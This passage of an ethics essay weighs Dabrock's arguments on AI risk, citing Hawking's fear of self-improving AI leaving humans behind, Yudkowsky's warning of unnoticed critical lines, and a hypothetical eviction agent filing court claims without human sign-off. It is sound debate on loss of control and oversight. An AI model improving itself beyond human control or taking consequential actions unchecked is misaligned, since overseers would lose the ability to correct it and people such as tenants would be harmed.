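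To answer Dabrock's question about model and use, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how it would happen. Hügel quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that an AI better than humans at designing AI would keep improving itself without human help and leave people behind. In that case the danger lies in the system, almost regardless of what any user wants from it. If a government gave a model command of its missiles and the model misread a radar signal, the danger would lie in the use. The government could prevent that disaster by forbidding one application, while preventing the one Hawking feared would call for limits on training.

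Expectations about how the technology will develop also matter here. Anyone who argues for Hawking's scenario would have to show how much of the work of building AI can be done by machines alone, and whether the resulting systems would pursue aims compatible with human ones. Researchers can measure the first, but the second is much harder to establish in advance.

Dabrock's list of questions includes none about probability. This hardly matters for ordinary harms such as false diagnoses, which a hospital can count. But two people could answer all his questions identically and still disagree about a pause if one puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

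Sober observation, too, works only if the warning signs come in time. In a passage Hügel quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who thought the open letter asked for far too little, warned that a laboratory might cross critical lines without noticing. A university that sees its essay assignments failing can change them the next year, but an irreversible harm can't be corrected afterwards, so people would have to agree beforehand which test result or incident would make them stop. Dabrock proposes no such trigger, and without one it is hard to distinguish sober observation from simply waiting.

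His later work does deal with a loss of control, but to other people. The title of his 2025 analysis, *Fünf nach zwölf* ("five past twelve"), suggests that the last moment to act, which Germans call "five to twelve", has passed. According to Tretter, the threat is a "digital neocolonialism" of technology companies and their political allies. That may be very bad, but voters and courts can in principle take power back from a company, and nothing in Tretter's summary suggests that Dabrock was discussing machines that escape everyone's control.

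### When models act

Most of the harms in the 2023 essay come from texts that people read. A slanted answer or a dull machine-written article does harm when a reader accepts it, but the reader has at least a chance to object. AI agents, the subject of Dabrock's 2026 article with Hahn and Tretter, can remove that chance.

Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to draft letters to tenants behind with the rent. A clerk notices that one tenant is only waiting for a late housing benefit payment, and deletes the letter. The association later replaces the chatbot with an agent that reads the accounts, sends the reminders and files for eviction. When the agent makes the same mistake, the eviction claim reaches the court overnight. The association can withdraw the claim, but perhaps not before the tenant has borrowed money at a bad rate or told her children that they are moving.

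Dabrock's principle that people are responsible for their omissions is more useful in such cases than it was in the argument about bans. The clerk and her manager can both truthfully say that they did not file anything. Under the principle, that does not excuse them, because somebody failed to require a signature before the agent filed in court, or to check what it had done the day before. The association could also forbid the agent to file evictions at all, which would be compatible with Dabrock's rejection of a general ban.
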